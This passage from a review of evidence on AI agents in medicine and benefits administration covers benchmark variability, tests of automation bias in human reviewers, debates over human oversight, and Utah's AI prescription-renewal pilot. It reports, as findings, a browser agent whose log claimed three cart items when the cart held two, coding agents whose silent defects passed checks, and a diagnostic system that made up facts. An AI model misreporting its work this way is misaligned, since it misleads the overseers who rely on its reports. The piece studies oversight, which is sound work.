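An agent's benchmark score can stay the same even when its actions change from run to run. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran 50 MedAgentBench tasks five times each with identical inputs and compared the orders. They used two small models that a hospital could run on its own computers, each at two levels of output randomness. At the higher level, the larger model placed orders in 43 tasks, and the set of orders differed between runs in every one. In 26 of these tasks it ordered something in some runs and nothing in others, and in 28 it recorded a different value, dose or laboratory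 test. The benchmark marked every run as a fail in 22 of the 43 tasks, so the score didn't reflect the variation in those tasks.

With randomness set close to its minimum, the same model still gave different orders in 11 of 21 tasks. These models passed only 18% to 31% of attempts, far below current leading systems, and the study claims only that such variation exists and that the score can miss it. A missing potassium order and an order for ten times the dose both count as a fail, though they can have very different effects on a patient.

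### Benefits rules and claims

Far fewer tests cover welfare, and most of those assess advice or a single judgement of eligibility. The most current, Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench*, has 459 question scenarios about SNAP, the American food assistance programme, with scoring guides that policy experts validated. The model advises a simulated beneficiary and takes no action on a claim. On 12 October 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 76.93%.

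In the original study from June 2026, the ability to ask follow-up questions raised the average score from 28.2% to 52.7%, while web search alone raised it only to 32.7%. Models struggled with local office procedures, recent changes in the law and questions that combined several rules. Scores were lowest on denials and fraud, but the published breakdown has only three questions on denials and six on fraud.

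Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) tested eligibility decisions directly in *Confidently Wrong*. They work for Aethis, which makes a competing rule engine. Their 225 scenarios cover UK immigration requirements, an invented insurance policy and an invented law on certifying spacecraft. The hard cases have nested exceptions, where one condition lifts a requirement and another can reinstate it. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of 68 spacecraft scenarios right. The researchers reran the seven it got wrong ten times each, and all 70 answers were wrong.

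In the March baseline, all of the model's errors were rejections of eligible people. Prompting the model to consider each exemption separately cut wrongful rejections from seven to four but produced 20 wrongful approvals. By April the model's error rate on the spacecraft scenarios had dropped from 10% to 1.5%, although its version name hadn't changed, so an agency's test results can go out of date without notice. The company's own engine made no errors on the 225 scenarios, but this is a weak result because the engine executes formal rules and the benchmark measures agreement with formal rules.

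Tax calculations need similar skills. Bock, Molise and colleagues (2025) found in *TaxCalcBench* that leading models of the time calculated fewer than a third of simplified US federal tax returns correctly. The models misused tax tables, made arithmetic errors and got eligibility wrong. Models have changed a great deal since July 2025, so the types of error are more informative than the score.

Other projects supply parts of a better test. *Program Synthesis Dialog Agents for Interactive Decision-Making* (2025) introduced BeNYfits, in which an agent questions a simulated user, in as few turns as possible, to decide whether they qualify for public benefits. *SNAP scenarios* has 500 questions, with topics based on the errors that national quality control finds in benefit amounts. All Tech Is Human's *The Missing Ingredient in Government AI* describes a 30-question pilot and argues that tests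 should track how quickly models take in policy changes. The Beeck Center's *The Digital Benefits Network and Massive Data Institute Experiment with AI* reports an experiment in which researchers used language models to turn seven states' SNAP and Medicaid rules into code. Rules with complex logic still needed outside knowledge and human oversight.

None of these tests follows a claim from application to payment. A test that did would need simulated claimants with payslips, medical reports and data from other agencies, some of it missing or contradictory. The agent would have to request missing information, calculate the award, update the record and write to the claimant. The test would score the amount, the start date and the record entries, and count wrongful refusals separately from wrongful awards. It should also include claims for which the only correct action is to hand the case to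 an official.

The test would also need repeated runs, a rule change partway through, and enough claimants with irregular pay or unusual households to measure each group's error rate separately. Experienced caseworkers would have to process the same claims, because without their results nobody could tell whether a score of 80% was worse than current practice.

### Agents that check other agents

If single agents are unreliable, developers can use other agents to check them. In *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) built such a system, modelled on a hospital hierarchy. One agent reads the case and recruits others as reviewers, in roles such as nurse, physician or cardiologist. A second agent sorts the reviewers into three tiers and sends the case to a starting tier. Each reviewer returns a risk level, a confidence score, its reasoning and a recommendation on whether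 to escalate. If any reviewer recommends escalation, the case can go up a tier, but the agents there may refuse it and send it back with comments. A final agent reads all the opinions and writes the answer.

Kim and colleagues tested the system on five health care safety benchmarks, which score answers to individual cases rather than sequences of actions. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it scored 62.0% on medical triage, compared with 53.2% for the same model working alone and 57.1% for the best alternative method. On a test with adversarial questions, it scored 64.6%, compared with 60.6% for the best alternative. The margins on the other three benchmarks were about a point or less. The system still led on four of the five when each alternative was judged by its best result with any of three models.

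Those main results all used Gemini 2.5 Pro. The "nurse" and the "cardiologist" were the same model with different instructions, so if it hadn't learned about a drug interaction, changing its role wouldn't supply that information. The study's comparisons suggest that the agents' errors overlapped. A simple majority vote among agents scored 54.1% on triage, less than one percentage point above a single agent, and did worse than a single agent on three of the other four benchmarks. Structured review did better than voting, so some errors do depend on the role or can be caught in discussion. Using models from different companies might reduce the overlap, but Hossain and colleagues also found correlated errors among ten different models.

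In a separate study with clinicians, expert feedback raised the system's triage accuracy from 40% to 60%. The system's requests for human help often came when agents were highly confident but rated the case as high or critical risk. A system that requests help only when it is uncertain would not have referred those cases to a person, including any in which it was confidently wrong.

### Whether sound parts make a sound whole

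Most of these scores come from tests of one agent doing one job. Engineers usually test the parts of a system, then a limited set of connections between them, and infer that the whole will work. Mirto and colleagues argue that this inference is weak for agents. The same starting point can lead to different sequences of steps, so testers can't list every connection in advance. Goals such as "escalate appropriately" have no exact condition for passing. An agent's surroundings and memory also change after testing.

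They still consider component tests necessary, but also want developers to test complete runs and deliberately difficult scenarios, and to monitor systems after release. They illustrate the argument by tracing failures step by step in medicine, industry and transport. The medical trace is constructed from mechanisms in the literature and invented defects and thresholds, and they label such traces "not empirical evidence". It can show how parts that work individually might fail together, but not how often this happens.

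χ-Bench provides a small empirical test. On 23 prior authorization tasks, an agent acting for the provider passed 30.4% when it worked alone. Chen and colleagues then added a second agent to act for the insurer and required both to pass. None of the tasks did. In 18, the insurer's side never finished the medical director's decision.

Some of that fall is expected, because both sides have to pass. The same model passed 32% of insurer reviews in the main test, so if the two results were independent, about 10% of the joint tasks, or two of the 23, should have passed. With so few tasks, the difference between two and none could be chance. The conversations between the sides are better evidence for Mirto and colleagues' argument. The agents never requested a discussion between the treating doctor and the insurer's doctor in the five tasks that required one, but held two in cases that didn't. A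 test of either agent alone could easily miss this, because one agent has to request the discussion and the other has to respond.

### What simulation leaves out

Real records are messier than test records. PhysicianBench kept many of the irregularities in its patients' data, but it put each record in one system and one standard format. Physicians also checked that the instructions were unambiguous and that the record matched the task. A clinic's agent may have to work with a scanned letter from another hospital and two conflicting medication lists. HealthAgentBench plants errors in a database, but some, such as physically impossible values, are easier to recognise than a plausible entry in the wrong patient's file.

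Patients and claimants also leave things out. Someone may forget to mention a herbal remedy, hide how much they drink, or not realise that a partner's overtime affects their benefit. Test designers can write a simulated patient who conceals a fact, but only if they think of that fact. The simulated person also doesn't get tired or worry about losing income, and may answer the tenth question as patiently as the first.

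A test usually ends when the agent places the order or closes the case, so it leaves out later harm, such as a patient on warfarin bleeding a week later or a refused claimant falling behind on rent. Checks on the record can catch a missing follow-up order if the test's designers required one, but they can't show whether anyone would have noticed the omission in time or how much harm it would have done.

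Researchers have begun to simulate institutional pressures such as workload. Chen and colleagues gave two agents all 25 tasks of one kind in a single session. GPT-5.5's average across the three kinds of work fell from 21% to about 4%, and Claude Opus 4.7's from 24% to 4%. The agents opened many cases at once, saved partial work and left most unfinished. A developer could avoid much of this by starting a new session for each case.

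Other pressures come from the organisation. An insurer may want fewer expensive approvals, or an agency may have a backlog and a target for closing claims. Either could restrict which outcomes its agent can choose or how many cases it can escalate. The simulated insurer had no budget to protect, so its results can't show how an agent would behave under those restrictions.

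## Experiments on people who check AI decisions

The simulated tests scored agents working without human review. Most systems in clinical use still have a person checking them, so the outcome also depends on what that person notices. The chain calculations assumed that reviewers catch 60% of errors. Researchers can replace this assumption with a measured rate by giving people advice known to be wrong and counting how often they accept it.

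Most of these experiments study *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when the available evidence shows it is wrong. They usually involve advisory tools. Studies of people supervising agents are smaller, and several use programming and web tasks.

### Doctors given flawed advice

Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested how far doctors follow a chatbot's mistakes in a trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025. *Trust or Verify?* (2025) sets out the plan for the trial, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. The 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, chosen at random, the researchers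 had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

Doctors offered sound chatbot advice scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those offered flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the sound-advice group and 76.1% in the flawed-advice group. About 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

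These averages include the three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the flawed advice lowered the average by about 28 points in the cases where it appeared. Twenty hours of training didn't prevent this drop, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped. The trial also had no group working without AI.

Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than the ones a system makes by itself. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) used natural errors. They asked 46 doctors in dermatology to answer 16 questions each, first alone and then after seeing an answer from CORA, an AI system that searches medical literature and cites its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. After seeing CORA's answers, the doctors corrected 110 of their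 own wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

The published counts also allow an estimate of the catch rate. CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, and the doctors finished with the right answer in 31 of those, or 34%. They had started with the right answer in 48 of the 92 but gave it up in 17. In the other 44, they started with a wrong answer and never reached the right one. A doctor who doesn't know the answer has little chance of correcting the AI, however sceptical they are. With a catch rate of 34% at each step, the nine-step benefits chain would be right about 89% of the time, compared with 93% at the assumed 60%.

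CORA's citations seemed to both help and mislead the same doctors. Doctors who started with the right answer kept it in only 8 of 23 decisions when they judged that a citation supported CORA's wrong answer, compared with 23 of 25 when they saw no such support. The citations may not have caused this difference, because the doctors judged the support themselves, and someone already persuaded by an answer may read its sources more generously.

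### Experience, explanations and accurate systems

Experience helps reviewers catch AI errors, but even very experienced reviewers miss many. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

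| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column in effect shows how often each group caught the AI's errors, and even the most experienced group did so less than 60% of the time. The ten correct suggestions at the start may have lowered these rates by building trust in the AI, though a good real system would build trust in the same way.

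Training level also mattered in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a randomised study of breast-imaging cases presented as text. The odds of being swayed were about a tenth as high for the more advanced trainees as for the less advanced ones, but the study had only 20 residents, so the size of that effect is very uncertain.

Explaining the advice has been less successful. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't remove the effect. It also summarises trials by Goh and by Everett in which doctors working with a language model did not automatically do better than the model alone.

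Automation bias does less damage when the system is seldom wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a crossover trial with 5,264 AI-assisted readings. Pathologists corrected a wrong diagnosis in 477 readings and became less accurate in 32 (0.6%). This is strong evidence that the assistance did more good than harm in that trial. But the 0.6% is a share of all readings, not of the system's errors, so it doesn't show how many errors the pathologists would catch if the system got worse.

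### Officials and algorithmic advice

Public officials sometimes follow algorithms selectively. In *‘Just like I thought’*, Dutch police officers used a realistic mock system for predictive policing. They trusted and followed its recommendations when these matched their professional intuition, and explanations made no difference to their trust. Such officers may reject a bad recommendation that looks odd, but will probably accept one that repeats a mistake they would have made anyway.

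People who check AI decisions may be more likely to accept a prediction that matches their prejudices. In Dutch experiments on decisions about teachers, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. They were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. But with either source, they were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher came from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. A later round with civil servants did not find this pattern. It took place shortly after a scandal over discrimination in Dutch childcare benefits, which may have made officials more careful.

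None of these participants was deciding a benefit claim, but the experiments suggest that an agency can't judge how well its staff review a system's decisions just by counting how often they override it. The agency would also need to know whose cases they override, because staff could correct the errors that affect some groups and accept those that affect others.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

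Many governments allow public bodies to use algorithms as long as a person oversees the decisions. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 documents that set out this condition. Twenty-three were passed or proposed laws, eight were policy guidance, and the other ten concerned risk assessments used in American criminal justice and a child welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania.

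Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment of a particular decision, such as a judge choosing whether to follow a risk score. He argues that policies requiring this oversight assume people can spot and correct an algorithm's mistakes, while most research suggests they can't do this reliably. He says the requirement also does harm, because it makes a faulty tool look acceptable, so nobody addresses its basic faults, and lets vendors and agencies shift the blame to front-line staff.

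Green would still allow algorithms and human review, but he proposes that an agency first justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision. The agency would need evidence that the planned oversight works and that the algorithm improves human decisions. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could use the tool only after approval. If a tool violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy, adding a reviewer wouldn't make it acceptable.

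One reply is that an imperfect check is still better than none. If reviewers catch a third of errors and introduce few of their own, a third of the people who would have received a wrong decision get the right one. This is a good reason to keep reviewers on a system that an agency would use anyway. But two-thirds of the errors remain, so it does not answer Green's objection to adopting a system *because* someone will review it.

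The police experiment supports another reply, since *'Just like I thought'* concludes that officials' discretion could correct faulty recommendations. The same finding limits the hope that a fair AI system could correct human bias. The public review Green proposes can stop an agency from buying a bad tool, but some form of case review is still necessary to catch a good tool's misreading of one claimant's payslip.

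*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that research on oversight consists largely of conceptual work and controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks. People might do better with familiar cases and real responsibility. They might also do worse, because human overseers often have many cases and a tight schedule, as Green says in a University of Michigan news item (Hindi, 2025, *Green*). This uncertainty weakens the general claim that people can't oversee algorithms more than it weakens Green's demand for evidence about the particular form of oversight.

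### Redesigning the check

Reviewers who perform badly under one design may do better under another. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested a change to the display. In the study, 72 doctors with AI training worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general benchmark accuracy, plus an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each case. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

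The traffic light was based on the average rating from three language models of different families. The researchers had inserted the errors into ChatGPT's advice, so there was no reason to expect the three models to share them. The light may be less useful for errors that ChatGPT makes on its own. If the three models share such an error, a green light could make doctors more confident in the wrong advice.

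Google has tested a larger change, in which an AI system interviews the patient by text and a doctor reviews the case later. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, g-AMIE, which is instructed not to give the patient a diagnosis or personal medical advice. A second agent screens every reply for such advice. After the conversation, the system writes a structured note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A primary care doctor reads these alongside the full transcript, edits them, and either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

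Actors played patients in 60 invented scenarios. For comparison, 20 early-career doctors and 20 nurse practitioners or physician assistants conducted interviews under the same restrictions as the AI. The 20 reviewers were more experienced doctors who didn't know whether a person or the AI had conducted each interview.

g-AMIE asked about more of the warning symptoms than either group and had the best diagnoses. Its leading diagnosis was right in 81.7% of scenarios, compared with 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 53.3% for the early-career doctors. Independent doctors also preferred the overall result after review. Vedadi and colleagues caution that the unfamiliar restrictions probably made the human groups look worse than they would in their normal work.

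The review added much less. The independent raters judged that the reviewers' edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in about 4 of the 60 scenarios and worsened them in 13. Edits to the early-career doctors' diagnoses improved them in 12. The reviewers may have improved g-AMIE's work less often partly because a better draft leaves less to correct. The raters may also have disagreed with the reviewers about what a good note should contain. The reviewers did consistently correct facts that g-AMIE had made up. Even so, the improvement came mainly from the AI's interview and draft, so the study is weak evidence that reviewer sign-off makes such a system safer.

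Reviewing g-AMIE's work took about 40% less of a doctor's time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. It took slightly longer than reviewing the human groups' notes, probably because g-AMIE wrote more. The reviewers found the work demanding, and in interviews they said they wanted more ways to contact the patient or escalate the case. An organisation that wanted to save more time would have to shorten the review, and the study didn't test what reviewers would miss if they had less time.

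A supervisor who watches a conversation live can intervene before any harm occurs, but this takes more time. Vedadi and colleagues describe Mo, a medical chat agent from the company Alan, for which a general practitioner must rate every reply within 15 minutes. Google also tried AMIE, the system from which it developed g-AMIE, with real patients in a primary care clinic, where safety supervisors watched the conversations. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), the supervisors said they mostly observed once the conversation had begun. They thought the AI might save time in history-taking but warned that clinicians could rely too much on its output or fixate on its first diagnosis.

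### Why an agent is harder to review

A doctor can check one recommendation against the patient's chart, but a person checking an agent has to judge a whole series of actions, usually from a record or summary that the agent produced. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied this with an agent that uses a web browser. In one task, the agent recorded in its log that it had added three items to a shopping cart. The participant believed the log, but the cart contained only two items.

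Twelve people took part in each of the three studies. The existing display, which listed every step, was long and tiring to read, and participants missed small errors that changed the result. When people accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A redesigned display, which showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, helped participants find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. When participants using the new display missed an error, they were more confident in the agent than people using the old one.

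Errors that produce no warning are especially hard to find. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people supervise a coding agent that sometimes failed visibly and sometimes produced a silent defect that passed the available checks. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while remaining highly confident. Many ran generic checks that couldn't have revealed the problem. In a benefits case, an award calculated correctly from the wrong income resembles a silent defect because, unlike when the system rejects a payment, every later step appears to work.

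These studies measured how people check agents on coding and web tasks, so applying their findings to doctors and caseworkers is an inference. Professionals know their field better, but they may also have less time per case and no easy way to check whether a recorded income or symptom is true.

The effect of rare errors is also mostly inferred, because the two trials by Qazi and colleagues planted errors in half of the recommendations. Suppose a caseworker needs two minutes to check each of the nine steps in the benefits chain, and each step is right 99.9% of the time. A full check takes 18 minutes, so the caseworker can check about 23 claims in a seven-hour day and will meet a wrong one about once a week. People may stop checking carefully long before they meet an error. One person whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed described checking an AI's work at first, then handing the task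 over once it seemed to be doing a good job. An interview can't show how much this lowers the share of errors people catch, and the experiments in this section were too short to measure it over months.

High volume adds pressure to check less, as in the very short reviews reported at some insurers. How much checking a system needs depends on more than its accuracy. Wang and colleagues cite a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of cases and the other 29.6%. If those percentages applied to 10,000 benefit claims, the first system would need 960 more reviews, which an agency would miss if it compared only accuracy.

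Finally, the error may have happened many steps before the one the reviewer sees. In the warfarin example, nothing in the agent's summary would show a doctor that the medication list was out of date. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to an algorithm more as its output becomes harder to verify. Distant errors are therefore probably harder to catch, but none of these experiments planted errors at different steps of a care or benefits chain and compared the catch rates.

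*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing their outputs, and need to supervise agents while they run. This would let a caseworker correct a wrong income figure before the agent uses it to calculate the award. But caseworkers would have to pay attention at several points in every claim, and if the agent is nearly always right, they may stop noticing its mistakes, as they may when reviewing outputs.

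## Utah's trials of AI prescribing

An AI system that renews prescriptions a clinician has already written has been in use in Utah since January 2026. Its decisions concern real patients' medicines, whereas the wrong advice in the experiments on reviewers never reached a patient. Of the deployed systems with a public record, this one, built by the telehealth company Doctronic, comes closest to making care decisions autonomously. But physicians are still checking its decisions, and in the results published so far, no renewal went ahead without a physician's approval. If the system performs well, the state plans to let it act before anyone checks.

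The pilot relies on a state waiver programme. Utah's legislature created an AI policy office in 2024 and let it relax state rules for a company for a limited time, partly to find out whether the rules need changing. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the field's regulator must also agree, and an agreement is not a state endorsement. Doctronic's regulator is the Division of Professional Licensing.

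### From request to pharmacy

The office, the division and the company signed their contract in October 2025. The office has published it as *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, with Doctronic's safety plan attached as Schedule B. The plan fixes the order of the main steps, so the system has less freedom than an agent that chooses its own steps. Within those steps, AI software asks the patient questions and evaluates the answers.

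1. **Identity.** The patient opens a free account and proves who they are through an outside verification service.
2. **Proof of prescription.** The patient uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug, the dose and the name, and compares the name with the verified identity.
3. **Pharmacy record.** The system searches Surescripts, a national database of dispensed prescriptions. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, it sends the case to a Utah-licensed clinician.
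4. **Questions.** The system asks what the drug is for and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, other medicines and supplements, allergies, symptoms, recent illness and any laboratory tests that the patient should have had.
5. **Decision.** The system applies clinical guidelines to the answers, then either recommends a renewal or escalates the case to a physician.
6. **Dispatch.** An approved renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days goes to the patient's pharmacy with a label showing that an AI system generated it. A pharmacist who has doubts can refer it to a Doctronic physician.

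The system cannot start a new drug or change a dose. It must escalate cases that are complex, contain conflicting information or suggest a complication from the medicine, and the patient can ask for a physician at any point.

If an identity or label check fails, the patient gets an email address for technical support rather than a referral to a physician. Someone who has changed their surname since the last prescription could be turned away before answering any medical questions.

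### The drugs and the waived rules

Schedule C of the contract lists 192 drugs, including common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression, as well as contraceptives. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) names four exclusions: controlled substances, injectables, short-course antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The list omits warfarin, a blood thinner that requires regular blood tests, but includes two newer blood thinners, apixaban and rivaroxaban. These don't need the same regular tests, though they can also cause serious bleeding.

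Normally only a licensed prescriber can renew a prescription. Under the contract, the division will not penalize Doctronic's use of AI for renewals under its rules on unlawful conduct, which cover unlicensed practice. It also relaxed parts of the telehealth law, so the AI system doesn't have to create a medical record and make it available to the patient.

Each renewal carries a licensed physician's name, even if that physician has had no contact with the patient. The division agreed not to discipline physicians solely for being the named prescriber. Privacy law still applies under the contract, and patients can still sue if they are harmed.

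### Three phases of review

Schedule B reduces human review in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, the system sends renewals directly and a physician reviews every one afterwards. After that, physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives a different account, with a 10% sample in phase two and random sampling in phase three. That would mean much less review in phase two than the signed contract requires.

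The state has since changed the condition for leaving phase one. According to the office's FAQ, each group of medicines now advances separately, once pharmacies have filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the office has approved the move. Under the original rule, most of the 250 could have been for blood pressure and cholesterol, with hardly any for blood thinners. If the groups are the nine drug classes in Schedule C, the whole list would need at least 2,250 reviewed prescriptions to leave phase one. But the blood-thinner class includes aspirin, so many of the 250 prescriptions needed for apixaban to advance could be aspirin renewals.

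By the 3/*N* rule, 250 renewals without an error would be compatible with an error rate of up to 1.2%. At that rate, 120 of the next 10,000 renewals in the group would be wrong. If the reviewing physicians notice only 60% of errors, the upper limit rises to 2%. Adding 1,000 error-free reviews from phase two would lower the limit to 0.24%, or to 0.4% if physicians notice only 60% of errors. Phase two is therefore better at revealing rare errors, but patients may already have the medicine when an error is found.

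Physician review is weaker in phase three. If physicians checked 5% of renewals, the system would have to renew 60,000 prescriptions before they had a 95% chance of seeing an error that occurs in 1 in 1,000 renewals.

The contract makes agreement between the AI and physicians a benchmark, but sets no rate Doctronic must reach. The decision to advance therefore depends heavily on the office's judgement.

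### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months, all from phase one. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* and Fierce Healthcare report the percentages, shown below as numbers per 100 requests.

| What happened | Requests per 100 |
|---|---|
| **AI recommended renewal** | **72** |
| First physician agreed | 66 |
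| First physician wanted more information, second approved | 4 |
| Neither physician approved | 2 |
| **AI escalated to a physician** | **28** |
| Physician agreed with the escalation | 19 |
| Physician thought it overcautious | 9 |

The first physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. The state also reported that at least one physician approved 97% of them. The higher figure is less informative because the second physician reviewed only the cases that the first had queried, so the second review could only raise the approval rate. If the second physician had also reviewed the 66 approved renewals and queried 9% of them, about six more would have been in dispute, and both physicians would have approved only about 60 of the 72.

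The results have other limits. The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. They judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered, so they had little chance of noticing an illness the patient hadn't mentioned. The 72 and the 28 add up to all 100 requests, so the figures apparently leave out people who failed the identity or label check.

High agreement between the reviewers and the system could mean that the system is accurate or that the reviewers tend to accept what it recommends, as some doctors did with CORA's wrong answers. Utah's data don't show how often reviewers catch faulty recommendations. To measure this, the office could mix some deliberately faulty recommendations in with the real ones during phase one and withdraw any that a physician approves, so that none reaches a pharmacy.

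In *Healthcare AI*, slides for the medical licensing board, the State of Utah reported that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This suggests that some disagreements reflect ordinary differences in medical judgement. It doesn't show that the decisions were right, since two physicians reading the same incomplete history can make the same mistake.

Doctronic wants to reduce the nine overcautious escalations. Co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests. If the change affected only those nine, the share of requests recommended for renewal would rise from 72% to 81%. But a looser threshold might also lead the system to recommend renewal in some of the 19 cases that physicians thought they should review. The state says it is in no hurry to reduce overcaution.

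About three months into the pilot, the office stated in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that neither the company nor the public had reported any serious safety incidents to it. Doctronic rated the risk from its disagreements with physicians as ranging from none to minor-to-moderate. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities, but the office thought the safeguards in place made harm to typical users unlikely.

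The lack of serious incidents is encouraging, but it reflects the AI and the physicians working together. The office may also not hear of every injury, because the contract requires Doctronic to report harm it becomes aware of, and a patient who bleeds weeks after a renewal may not connect the bleeding to the renewal.

By May the office had started an independent review, but the state's published material included no results from it. In July the Associated Press article *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated refills soon and planned to publish peer-reviewed studies later in the year. The contract's 12-month term ended in October. The office says any continuation needs a new decision, and news coverage up to early November mentioned neither an extension nor a move to phase two.

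### The medical board's objection

Eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot. The state dates the letter to 20 April 2026, while Perrone dates it to March. The board had learned of the pilot only after it had started. Its chair, Alan Smith, a family physician speaking for himself, said to Perrone that he and his colleagues were in effect told they had no say.

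The board argued on medical grounds that a renewal is a fresh clinical decision, in which a physician has to reassess the dose, look for side effects and new interactions, and check that the drug still works. Smith said that when he sees patients after six months, their health or circumstances have often changed. He gave the example of blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer.

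The state refused to suspend the pilot. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials argued mainly that a physician still checked every renewal, so the pilot was already operating at the standard of care. They also said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch.

This is a good answer for phase one, but the board was also worried about the AI renewing prescriptions by itself. The state's reason for refusing will stop applying to each group of medicines when that group enters phase two. For that stage, the state relies on the system's questions, its escalation rules and the phase one results, which don't include a catch rate.

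The board and the office now work together more closely. The board has set up an AI working group that meets with the office and comments on proposals before approval. The office has also removed two drugs from Doctronic's list: flecainide, for irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a barbiturate in a headache medicine.

### What a pharmacy record leaves out

Doctronic's critics also objected that the system doesn't have the patient's full health record. Surescripts shows which drugs pharmacies have dispensed, but it doesn't reliably show laboratory results, blood pressure, new diagnoses or hospital notes. In its memorandum of 6 May 2026, the office acknowledges that a doctor may have stopped a drug at a recent visit while the dispensing data still show it as active. This is the same problem as the outdated warfarin entry in the opening example.

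The office compared the pilot with other ways of getting a renewal. A doctor covering for a colleague may approve a queue of requests without looking closely at recent tests. Utah pharmacists can give an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug, for 30 days or the amount last dispensed, without the prescriber's approval. Telehealth doctors often renew medicines for patients they have never met. Requiring a full record from Doctronic would therefore hold it to a higher standard than some existing services.

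The memorandum also acknowledges the weakness in this comparison: a pharmacist may know the patient and an emergency doctor can examine them, while Doctronic's system has only text, a photograph and the dispensing record. The pilot covers long-term illness, where earlier results and notes are most useful.

The office considered three options:

- require either access to the patient's record or a free telehealth appointment;
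- recommend both, and record the reason when a patient declines;
- leave the pilot unchanged.

The office chose to recommend both rather than require them. A strict requirement could exclude people with no regular doctor, who by one estimate make up 22.1% of adults in Utah. The office also argued that a requirement would add little safety, because the list already excluded the drugs for which a full record matters most.

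That last argument is hard to reconcile with the rest of the memorandum. The memorandum describes kidney tests as relevant to metformin and liver tests as relevant to statins, and both are on the list. It also proposes new conditions for several listed drugs. Before each refill of apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, Doctronic would have to ask about bleeding, new painkillers and planned procedures, and a yes to any of these would send the case to a physician. These patients would also need current laboratory results on file and regular visits to a physician. People taking chlorthalidone, a diuretic, would need a blood test within 30 days of their first refill. The system could not renew short courses of steroids by itself.

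These conditions would address much of Smith's concern about blood thinners. They might still miss an ulcer that hasn't bled, unless the patient mentioned it when asked about recent illness. The laboratory and visit requirements bring back some of the information in a health record, but also some of the appointments the pilot was meant to avoid.

### The case from access and missed medication

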